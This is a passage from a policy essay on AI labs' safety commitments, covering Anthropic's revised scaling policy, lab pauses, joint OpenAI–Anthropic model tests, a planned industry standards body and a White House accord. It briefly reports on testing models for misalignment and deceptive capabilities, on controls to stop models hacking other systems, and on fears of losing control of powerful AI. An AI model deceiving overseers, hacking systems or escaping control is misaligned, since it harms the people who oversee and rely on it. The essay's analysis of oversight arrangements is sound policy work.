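Competition was a factor throughout. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI adds that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced a very burdensome response.

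The policy describes a collective action problem, but Karnofsky writes, "I don't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem". He thinks a slowdown might be right for Anthropic if the rest of the field did the same, but he does not find that plausible. Meeting the higher levels on time would have meant pausing, potentially for years, or putting so much into security that the effect was much the same. He also wanted the change because he considered the old policy badly designed, and he had been pushing to change it for about a year.

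His view is compatible with the idea that too many rivals make restraint impossible, but also with the possibility that rivals sincerely think the danger is small. In that case, coordination would not help until the evidence improved. Anthropic's ambiguous test results make this second possibility easy to believe.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company keeps its existing safeguards and promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Stronger measures now depend on competitors:

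| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

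The old exception let Anthropic weaken its strong safeguards if others were careless, while the new policy starts from weaker safeguards and has Anthropic do more if others are careful. This matters a lot in an assurance game because if every lab waits for strong evidence that all the others are safe, none has to go first, and they can all stay at the lower level without breaking a promise. The promise that applies to a clear leader would avoid this, but three labs took turns in first place in the autumn of 2026. "Highly capable" is also a very high bar, since it means a model that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams.

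GovAI's first reaction was rather negative. Its researchers thought Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn public anger and perhaps a response from regulators. A report that admits high risk while defending the release would not have the same effect. They also feared other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules without publishing more in return. They argued that if the problem really was collective action, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

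They became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. But Anthropic still writes most of the reports on itself, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some called labs' safety commitments worthless. He asked why anyone else should make this commitment if Anthropic could not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the post asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance. By November, the complaint about broken promises had become part of a wider campaign against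 the company.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on how firm its original commitment was. Karnofsky points out that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy and had said it might do so if others did not follow. He concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had firmly committed to pausing even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cited METR's original proposal, in which developers say they will delay "if needed", and argued that it would be odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying". But the same proposal openly discusses exceptions, so both readings have support.

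Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected to have to choose between pausing and falling behind, though no rival's conduct had forced that choice. This makes the case weaker evidence about what labs do under pressure than its fame suggests, but strong evidence about what they are willing to promise. It also shows how easily one company can change its own rules, since Anthropic had issued four further versions of the policy by July.

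### Slowing down without having promised to

Nine months after it dropped the promise, Anthropic delayed training by six weeks anyway. It said it could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and related work. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors reward caution, but the delay evidently did not cause the share price to fall.

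*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's old policy could have required a pause lasting years. Anthropic faced much the same rivals in February as in November, so the number of rivals cannot explain why it accepted the six-week pause but refused to be bound to the potentially longer one. How far each pause would set Anthropic back can explain the choice, and so can its freedom to end the six-week pause whenever it liked.

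In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, OpenAI reported early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the highest danger level for cyberattacks under its framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring required about 20 per cent more computing. By December, OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary.

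Labs find it easier to slow down when they can change their minds later, but if a lab can cancel a delay at any time, its rivals have little reason to expect it to stay careful.

In his November essay, Amodei offers a different theory of how caution spreads. He describes telling new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The spread of safety frameworks from one company to 12 fits this account well. But publishing a framework is a small sacrifice compared with losing a good researcher, and a long pause is not, so the method probably works best for practices that labs are already most willing to adopt.

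### What a few labs have done together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The members are still exchanging safety information under their 2025 agreement. Each has good reason to continue, because a method that gets past one model's safeguards often works on another's. A lab that stopped contributing would also risk losing access to the others' information.

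The Forum's members also did much better on the White House commitments than the other signatories, averaging 74 per cent against 41. The Forum's technical reports, which it writes partly to help companies meet such commitments, may have helped. But its members are among the largest and most closely watched signatories, and would probably have scored well anyway. Most of what is known about the exchange of information comes from the Forum itself, and it would be hard to catch a member that held back an embarrassing discovery. xAI and the Chinese labs are not members.

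In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They looked for gaps in each other's safety work, for invented facts and for misalignment, which Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) describes as a model not doing what its builders want. Both companies published their results on 27 August.

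In these tests, Anthropic and OpenAI each let its main rival publish unflattering results about its products. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse, but also that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. The exchange also survived a commercial dispute. That same August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

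Neither lab risked much, though, because the models were already on the market. A bad result could embarrass a company but not delay a release.

The joint statement on cryptography that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December involved higher stakes. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both labs had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

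VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs and the government had been discussing the problem since the summer. They kept it secret for months, and rumours spread in the industry only in late November. The labs had kept quiet about a spectacular result even though they compete for prestige as well as customers.

The labs were less united on whether to stop this line of research. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked at least three labs, including Google, to pause it, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. The joint statement announces no pause and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The labs jointly promised secrecy and better safeguards, which were relatively small concessions, but did not jointly promise to give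 up the research. The National Security Agency (NSA) was also closely involved and, by VandeHei's account, sometimes slows unreleased models in secret, so the episode is only partly an example of voluntary cooperation.

Very large groups can also act together when little is required of each member. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks using AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes the letter's call for "collective action". Signing committed the companies to very little, and the warning may have helped some of them sell security products.

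### Does the number of parties or the cost matter more?

The table includes the open letter and Anthropic's promise for comparison, although neither is strictly a safety agreement. The cost estimates are rough.

| Case | Parties | Cost to each | Outside checking | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause (2023) | 1 | Potentially very high | Little | Withdrawn before it applied |
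| OpenAI and Anthropic's joint tests (2025) | 2 | Low | Each tested the other | Completed and published |
| Cryptography statement (2026) | 2 | Low to moderate | Some, by the US government | Secrecy held for months; no joint pause |
| Frontier Model Forum's information sharing (2025) | 6 | Low | None in public | Still running |
| White House commitments (2023) | 16 | Low to high | None at the time | Average score of 53% |
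| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 | Low to publish, very high to stop | None | At most 12 frameworks by early 2026; promise to stop untested |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | More than 25 | Moderate | European Commission | Meta refused, xAI signed one chapter; too early to judge |
| Open letter on cyberattacks (2026) | More than 100 | Almost none | None | Nothing to break |

Labs have generally kept commitments that required little of them, whether two labs were involved or 16, and have avoided, diluted or withdrawn more demanding ones. The number of parties is a weaker guide to which commitments held, since more than 100 companies signed a letter and a promise by one company collapsed. This pattern fits Barrett's finding that environmental treaties keep many members only when they achieve little.

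The comparisons within a single case are more convincing than the table as a whole, because the parties stayed the same while how much they had to give up changed. The White House signatories did well at describing their products but badly at documenting protection for their model weights. Anthropic accepted six weeks but would not be bound to a pause that might last years. Two labs agreed to keep their discoveries about encryption secret, but did not jointly agree to stop making them.

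The number of labs still matters, because labs that don't sign an agreement compete with those that do. Anthropic made its promise alone, so no other frontier developer was bound by it. A pause puts a lab at a disadvantage mainly because rivals can use the time to catch up, and the disadvantage grows with each close rival that hasn't signed. Part of what looks like an effect of how much a lab must give up may therefore be an effect of how many rivals stay outside the agreement.

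An agreement that requires large sacrifices from just two or three labs would help distinguish between the two explanations, but the table contains none. If the number of labs is the main obstacle, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google should find it fairly easy to agree on a delay of several months, at least while the next lab is far enough behind. If the main obstacle is the sacrifice required, they should struggle almost as much as seven labs would. The White House accord of September 2026 is too recent to support either explanation.

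A lack of enforcement could also explain the record. No outside body could punish labs for breaking the White House or Seoul commitments, so their weak results may show only that unenforced promises are weak. The EU code is the only case in the table with a regulator that can impose fines, and it has barely begun.

The eight cases in the table are far too few for statistics, especially since the same handful of companies appear in nearly all of them. The sample is also biased, because labs announce the agreements they reach, failed talks usually stay private, and companies rarely sign agreements they already expect to break. A single three-month pause by the three leading labs, whether they kept it or broke it, would be better evidence than all eight cases together.

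## What became of the 2026 plan for a shared standards body?

In 2026 the three leading labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, planned a self-regulatory body, an organisation paid for by the industry that would set safety standards for frontier models and check that its members followed them. The labs hoped to launch it by early 2027, and as of early December 2026 there was no public sign that they had. In the meantime, six companies signed a much weaker accord at the White House. Two of them, Meta and Nvidia, had reportedly opposed a version of the body that the government would have helped to run.

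### The order that Trump called off

In May 2026 the Trump administration was preparing an executive order on voluntary federal review of powerful new models. Semafor reported that the order would have created some oversight but would not have required companies to get a license before releasing a model. The White House called the order off on 21 May.

Semafor's unnamed sources credited the reversal to Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar who still advised Trump. They said the three succeeded because they could appeal to officials who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible, including some at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. People who hold that view argue that regulation could make the United States lose its narrow lead over China. Musk denied helping to stop the order. Another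 unnamed source said OpenAI had supported it.

According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the White House issued a different order on advanced AI on 1 June, and OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework the next day. The White House order was apparently the one that set out a lighter, voluntary review system for the government to develop with AI companies.

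In practice, the government became stricter that month. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's moves excessive. The episode gave them a commercial reason to want a permanent body, because a lab can plan for a known test more easily than for a sudden order.

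### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body funded by the labs. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports that it would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous.

Hassabis modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private organisation funded by its industry, but a firm that trades with the public must by law belong to it. It can fine or expel its members, and an expelled firm loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

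The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains how the AI version would work. Labs would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had proved effective.

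That last step would have dealt with several of the problems that make agreements among many labs harder. American holdouts could not have sold their models in the United States, and a single inspector would have replaced inspections between every pair of labs. But Chinese labs would have had to comply only if they wanted American customers, and the body could hardly have stopped Americans from downloading Chinese open-weight models.

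Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk all praised the proposal. Three days after Hassabis published it, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering something similar. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it.

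The government also negotiated with companies in private. On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House, which led to a new voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described the process later that week, when many details were still confidential. Labs that had not been at the meeting therefore could not know what the government would expect of their next models.

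### The calls to slow down

Employees also put pressure on the labs. More than 1,200 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier." They shared the view that a lab loses ground if it slows down alone, which is a reason to want a joint arrangement rather than to ask their own employer to stop. Employees cannot sign a safety agreement for their company, but frontier researchers are hard to replace, so their opinions carry more weight than those of most staff.

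Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. He wanted outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, which Huamani and Chan say meant offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did. For the industry as a whole, Amodei wanted common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from democratic governments.

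He also ranked possible agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's, by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop better versions of themselves. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

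Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He welcomed a federal framework but saw no need to wait for one, or for an antitrust exemption. Musk and Hassabis also supported a slowdown. They agreed on less than it seemed, because Altman had matched one specific promise and general support for a slowdown committed nobody to a particular speed.

Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called predictions of disaster irresponsible and "not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

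On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea. The talks had begun before Amodei's essay, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. So his essay did not start the three labs' cooperation, though it may have made them more willing to admit to it.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

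Nine days later the plan had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three labs intended to run it without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. OpenAI confirmed that the labs were working together, but nearly everything else known about the plan comes from that report's unnamed sources.

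The labs first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this version of the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The Chinese journalist 李, who retells The Information's report in more detail in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the order stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved.

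The authority would have four main jobs. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and specify how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The last job could be very useful, because a common definition of each promise would make it easier to settle disputes like the one over whether Google had kept its Seoul commitments.

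The organisers had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members of the working group thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more.

The organisers were considering candidates for the leading positions who included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised Trump on AI policy; Arati Prabhakar, who had directed the White House science office under Joe Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's foundation who advises CAISI. This range of backgrounds could reassure both parties and many safety researchers, but the organisers had not yet formally approached everyone on the list.

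The plan's main weakness was enforcement, since the labs had not said what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules. FINRA's threat of expulsion works because the law requires brokers to belong. A lab that left a private authority, or was expelled from it, could keep selling its models. Expulsion would hurt a lab if large customers or insurers insisted on the authority's approval, but the labs could not make them do so.

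One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution in response to public worry.

The labs had aimed to launch the authority by early 2027, so it was not yet late in early December. OpenAI was still proposing shared safety checks that month, which suggests that no common system was running.

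### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, Trump met the heads of leading AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, because Trump signed an executive order the same day telling the federal government to use the new term.

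The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). These include outside evaluators and independent oversight by each company's board. Companies would monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems.

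Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The signatories disagreed about whether further steps would follow the accord. Amodei called it only "a start", and Zuckerberg likewise said it was not the only thing they would ever do. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. The text mentions future "laws or regulations" but not what they might contain.

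Reactions outside the companies also varied. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though it left other questions open. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

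The White House set up a task force to follow up on the accord, and Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported in mid-October that it had adopted its charter. On 3 December, after a meeting between the task force and the six signatories, the White House announced the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

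- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews its compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders can at least ask in January whether all six companies have hired an auditor. But the commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The standards are also internal, so each company could meet the companies' deadline with different standards from the others.

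### What each company stood to gain

The companies' positions fit their commercial interests fairly well. The table's third column is an interpretation of those interests, not the companies' own account.

| Company | What it did | What it stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Hassabis proposed the body; helped to plan the private version | Can easily afford testing; would help to write the rules |
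| OpenAI | Reportedly backed the May order; helped to plan the private version | More predictable treatment after it had to change Sol |
| Anthropic | Called for limits on pace; helped to plan the private version | More predictable treatment after it had to disable two models |
| Meta | Zuckerberg reportedly lobbied against the May order and opposed a government-backed body; signed the accord | Trails the leaders, so new requirements could delay its attempt to catch up |
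| Nvidia | Huang opposed a government-backed body; signed the accord | Sells chips, so a slower industry might buy fewer |
| SpaceX | Musk praised Hassabis's plan and backed a slowdown, but reportedly lobbied against the May order, which he denied; signed the accord | Gains if the leaders slow down, loses if it has to slow down too |
| Microsoft | Nadella praised Hassabis's plan; did not sign the accord | Sells other companies' models as well as its own |

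A company can sincerely hold a view that is also profitable, so the match does not show that anyone was lying. Self-interest explains the leaders' support for standards better than their support for a slowdown. A slowdown lets followers catch up, as in the earlier example where the leader's position fell from 5 to 4. But a rich lab that already runs most of the tests loses little when they become compulsory, while a poorer rival may lose a lot.

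Musk's record is the hardest to interpret. If Semafor's sources were right, he opposed a federal order in May and praised a body under federal oversight in July. He may have changed his mind after the government's interventions in June or objected only to details of the order. His denial may also be true.

### What the accord leaves out

The next table compares the three versions. The first two were only plans, which tend to look stronger than anything companies have signed.

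| | Hassabis's proposal, July | Standards Authority, September | White House accord, with December deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | By the body, up to 30 days before release | Common standards for outside tests; the body might also run tests | Outside evaluation, but no common test announced |
| Incident reports | No rules reported | Common rules for safety and security incidents | No rules reported |
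| Auditors | Independent experts on the body's board review models | Must meet the body's qualifications | Each company hires its own |
| Enforcement | Eventually, no review would mean no US release | Undecided | None |
| Pace | The body could coordinate a slowdown | No role reported | No limit reported |
| Membership | Eventually every frontier developer releasing models in the US | Three founders; Meta and many open-weight developers outside at first | Six companies |
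| Government's role | Federal oversight | None | A task force that meets the companies |

The accord has twice as many members as the planned authority has founders, and it requires less of its members. The simplest explanation is that more companies had to agree. For example, if an agreement includes only rules that every party accepts, and each company has an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting any given rule, three companies would agree on 51 per cent of proposed rules and six companies on only 26 per cent.

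But the order of events doesn't fit this explanation very well. The biggest losses, federal oversight and the eventual legal requirement to take part, came between July and September, when only three companies were planning the body. The companies also could not have created either of these themselves, however well they cooperated.

The accord did not replace the authority either. The three labs can still set common standards among themselves while honouring the accord with Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They may have accepted weak terms at the White House partly because they expected to do more elsewhere. The administration, which preferred self-regulation, helped to write the accord, so the terms may reflect the White House's preferences as much as what six companies would accept.

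The larger membership brought some benefits. Meta and SpaceX, which had stayed out of some or all of the European Union's Code of Practice, now have public deadlines for hiring auditors. If those auditors are independent and competent, they would provide more outside checking than any of the 2023 White House commitments required in practice.

### Who would write the rules?

The main objection to the body is that it would lead to regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant to restrain them for their own benefit. Sacks had made this charge before the plan existed, when he accused Anthropic on X in October 2025 of using fear to pursue a strategy of regulatory capture. He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, he said that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government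 approval of models.

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the plan, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but complained about who would write them, who could take part and whose interests they would protect.

Capture could happen without bad faith, because even a well-intended safety rule can favour large firms. If testing a model costs $10 million, a lab with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.1 per cent of its revenue, while a lab with $100 million pays 10 per cent. Experts from the biggest labs would also tend to recommend the tests and safeguards their own companies already use. 李 reports that some people in the industry feared the authority would become a barrier to entry and make it hard for competitors, especially open-weight developers, to help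 set the standards.

Open-weight developers have an additional reason to worry, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. A rule requiring every developer to keep filtering dangerous requests and watching for misuse would therefore effectively ban releasing the weights of the models it covered, even if it contained no mention of open-weight models.

The usual reply is to exempt small developers. In October 2025, Amodei answered Sacks by pointing out that Anthropic had supported a California law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. The planned authority would likewise leave many open-weight developers out of its first round of evaluations and include them only if their models reached a capability threshold.

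That answer addresses the complaint about cost better than it addresses Gomez's complaint about who decides, since the authority would set the threshold itself. An exemption based on size also leaves a safety gap, because a model can be dangerous without leading the field. Epoch used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that does not lead the field, to build working attacks on a browser.

The Council on Foreign Relations' article proposes changes to the design. It compares labs that fund their own evaluators to the companies that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their debt before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to prevent such conflicts of interest by having more public governors than industry representatives, but the public governors can acquire them too. The article therefore recommends separating three jobs: defining "safe" and "tested", building the testing tools, and carrying out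 the evaluations. AI companies could pay for the tools but not for writing the definitions.

Money is only part of the difficulty. Labs currently decide for each release what outsiders may see, so even a well-funded evaluator can check only what a lab allows. The body would also need people who can test frontier models, most of whom work for AI companies. Its early access to every leading model would also make it a target for foreign spies.

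Other critics think self-regulation cannot be enough, however well the labs design it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Bill Gates also said in September that self-regulation was not enough.

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House would control. The law professor Kevin Frazier, in a paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of highly capable models. He also considers whether an AI version of FINRA would be constitutional. Courts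 have limited how far Congress can hand government power to a private organisation, which is one reason FINRA works under the SEC's supervision.

The charge of capture also applies to companies that prevent rules. If Semafor's sources are right, the heads of two companies that the May order would have covered helped persuade the White House to drop it. That fits the definition of capture at least as well as three labs planning to write their own standards. The labs' standards could burden their competitors, whereas stopping the order spared everyone new requirements and left any risk with the public.

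### Why did the government-backed plan fail?

White House politics is the most direct explanation. The government-backed version needed an executive order, and such an order twice failed to get through the administration in 2026. Trump also opposed federal legislation, and Congress was deadlocked. But the administration was divided: the Treasury secretary reportedly helped to design a regulator, and officials intervened forcefully in the release of individual models. A slightly different balance inside the White House might have produced a body with legal powers, even if the number of labs and their feelings about each other had stayed the same.

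The companies influenced that balance, so politics is not a fully separate explanation. Their business models help explain which companies objected. The three labs that planned the authority all sell access to leading models, while the most prominent opponents were a lab trying to catch up and a company that sells chips to everyone. But business models explain less about Microsoft and SpaceX, whose leaders praised the July proposal, and they cannot explain why the opponents prevailed, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also rich and well connected.

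The number of labs explains less here than in the models of races and treaties. Having more companies makes it more likely that one of them will have both a reason to object and influence with the president. But Nvidia's influence came from its chips, and it would have had the same interest in a fast-growing industry with only three labs. A government could also have required seven labs to join the body as easily as three.

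The private version should better test how the number of labs affects agreement, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer need anyone else's consent to launch it. If they adopt common tests and strict rules for reporting incidents, the accord's weakness will look more like a result of including companies with different interests. If they fail to agree on anything demanding, limiting the number of labs was evidently not enough to produce a strong agreement. They might still blame competition law, or say they cannot accept limits that don't bind Meta and the Chinese labs.

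Competition with China both helped and hurt the plan. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, officials sped up their work on clearer rules, according to Bloomberg's sources, but Sacks took the release as evidence that America was already restricting itself.

The longer the review, the more it would have helped China. Moonshot was 93 days behind the best public American model in December, so a 30-day review would have cut the American lead by about a third. Later reviews would not have cut it further, because each would have delayed a model by the same 30 days. The loss would have been smaller if labs had used those days for tests they already run before a release. Fear of China is therefore a weak reason to reject Hassabis's review, but a much stronger reason to reject a long slowdown, which his body could also have coordinated.

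## Who is hostile to whom in the debate about AI?

Some opponents of the standards body disliked its rules, and others distrusted the companies that would write them. Political scientists separate these two kinds of division. Issue polarisation is the division of opinion on a question into opposed groups. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the people on the other side, however close or far apart their opinions are. Researchers often measure it with "feeling thermometers". In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), for example, Americans rated Republicans and Democrats from 0 (extremely cold) to 100 (extremely warm), and separately described their views on an issue.

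Disagreement and personal dislike can each exist without the other. Two engineers can disagree about releasing a model and remain friends, and the heads of two labs with nearly identical safety rules can loathe each other.

The public can also divide differently from its leaders (politicians, executives and activists). Voters disagree somewhat about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by the research centre AP-NORC in which 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said it was too fast. Voters' feelings about the camps in the AI debate are harder to measure, because many people have never heard of those camps. The reputations of AI companies give a rough idea. In the Axios Harris Poll, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according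 to The Washington Times (2026).

Among leaders, David Sacks and Steve Bannon, both allies of Donald Trump, were divided over an issue. Sacks wanted to stop states from regulating AI, and Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, opposed him. Sam Altman showed affective hostility in February 2026, when he responded to a rival's advertisements by calling the company authoritarian.

### What the camps believe

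People who want restraint argue that AI is improving faster than researchers are learning to control it, and that humanity might not get a second chance after losing control of a very powerful system. People who want speed reply that delay also harms people, because better AI could bring cures sooner. They also fear that safety rules would give governments too much power and protect big companies from start-ups. Much of this dispute is about the burden of proof. People who find a catastrophe plausible want developers to show that a model is safe, while those who find it far-fetched want regulators to show that it is dangerous.

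A second dispute divides people who want AI companies to be more careful. Some stress present harms, such as biased decisions about jobs and policing, low pay for data workers, and the power of a few companies. These harms often fall on people with little influence. Others can accept all of that and still give priority to preventing human extinction, because extinction would kill everyone and could never be undone.

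The labs quarrel over both principle and business. OpenAI's leaders emphasise giving as many people as possible access to AI, including those who cannot pay. Anthropic's leaders argue that a lab at the frontier can set stricter standards and press others to follow. The two companies also sell competing products.

Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* begins the camps' shared history in about 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists. Its members included Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in about 1998 wanted superhuman intelligence as fast as possible. In 2010 Yudkowsky, by then worried about safety, introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who soon gave them their first major funding. Justen discloses that he works for a journalism centre funded by Coefficient Giving, one of the largest donors to AI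 safety, so he is not a neutral guide to the camps.

The safety camp is split over Anthropic. Justen reports that people close to Yudkowsky tend to see the company as hypocritical for building what it warns against, while people close to Coefficient Giving are more likely to see it as the careful developer that could set standards and raise the alarm. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic in January 2025.

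### Where "doomer" and "accelerationist" come from

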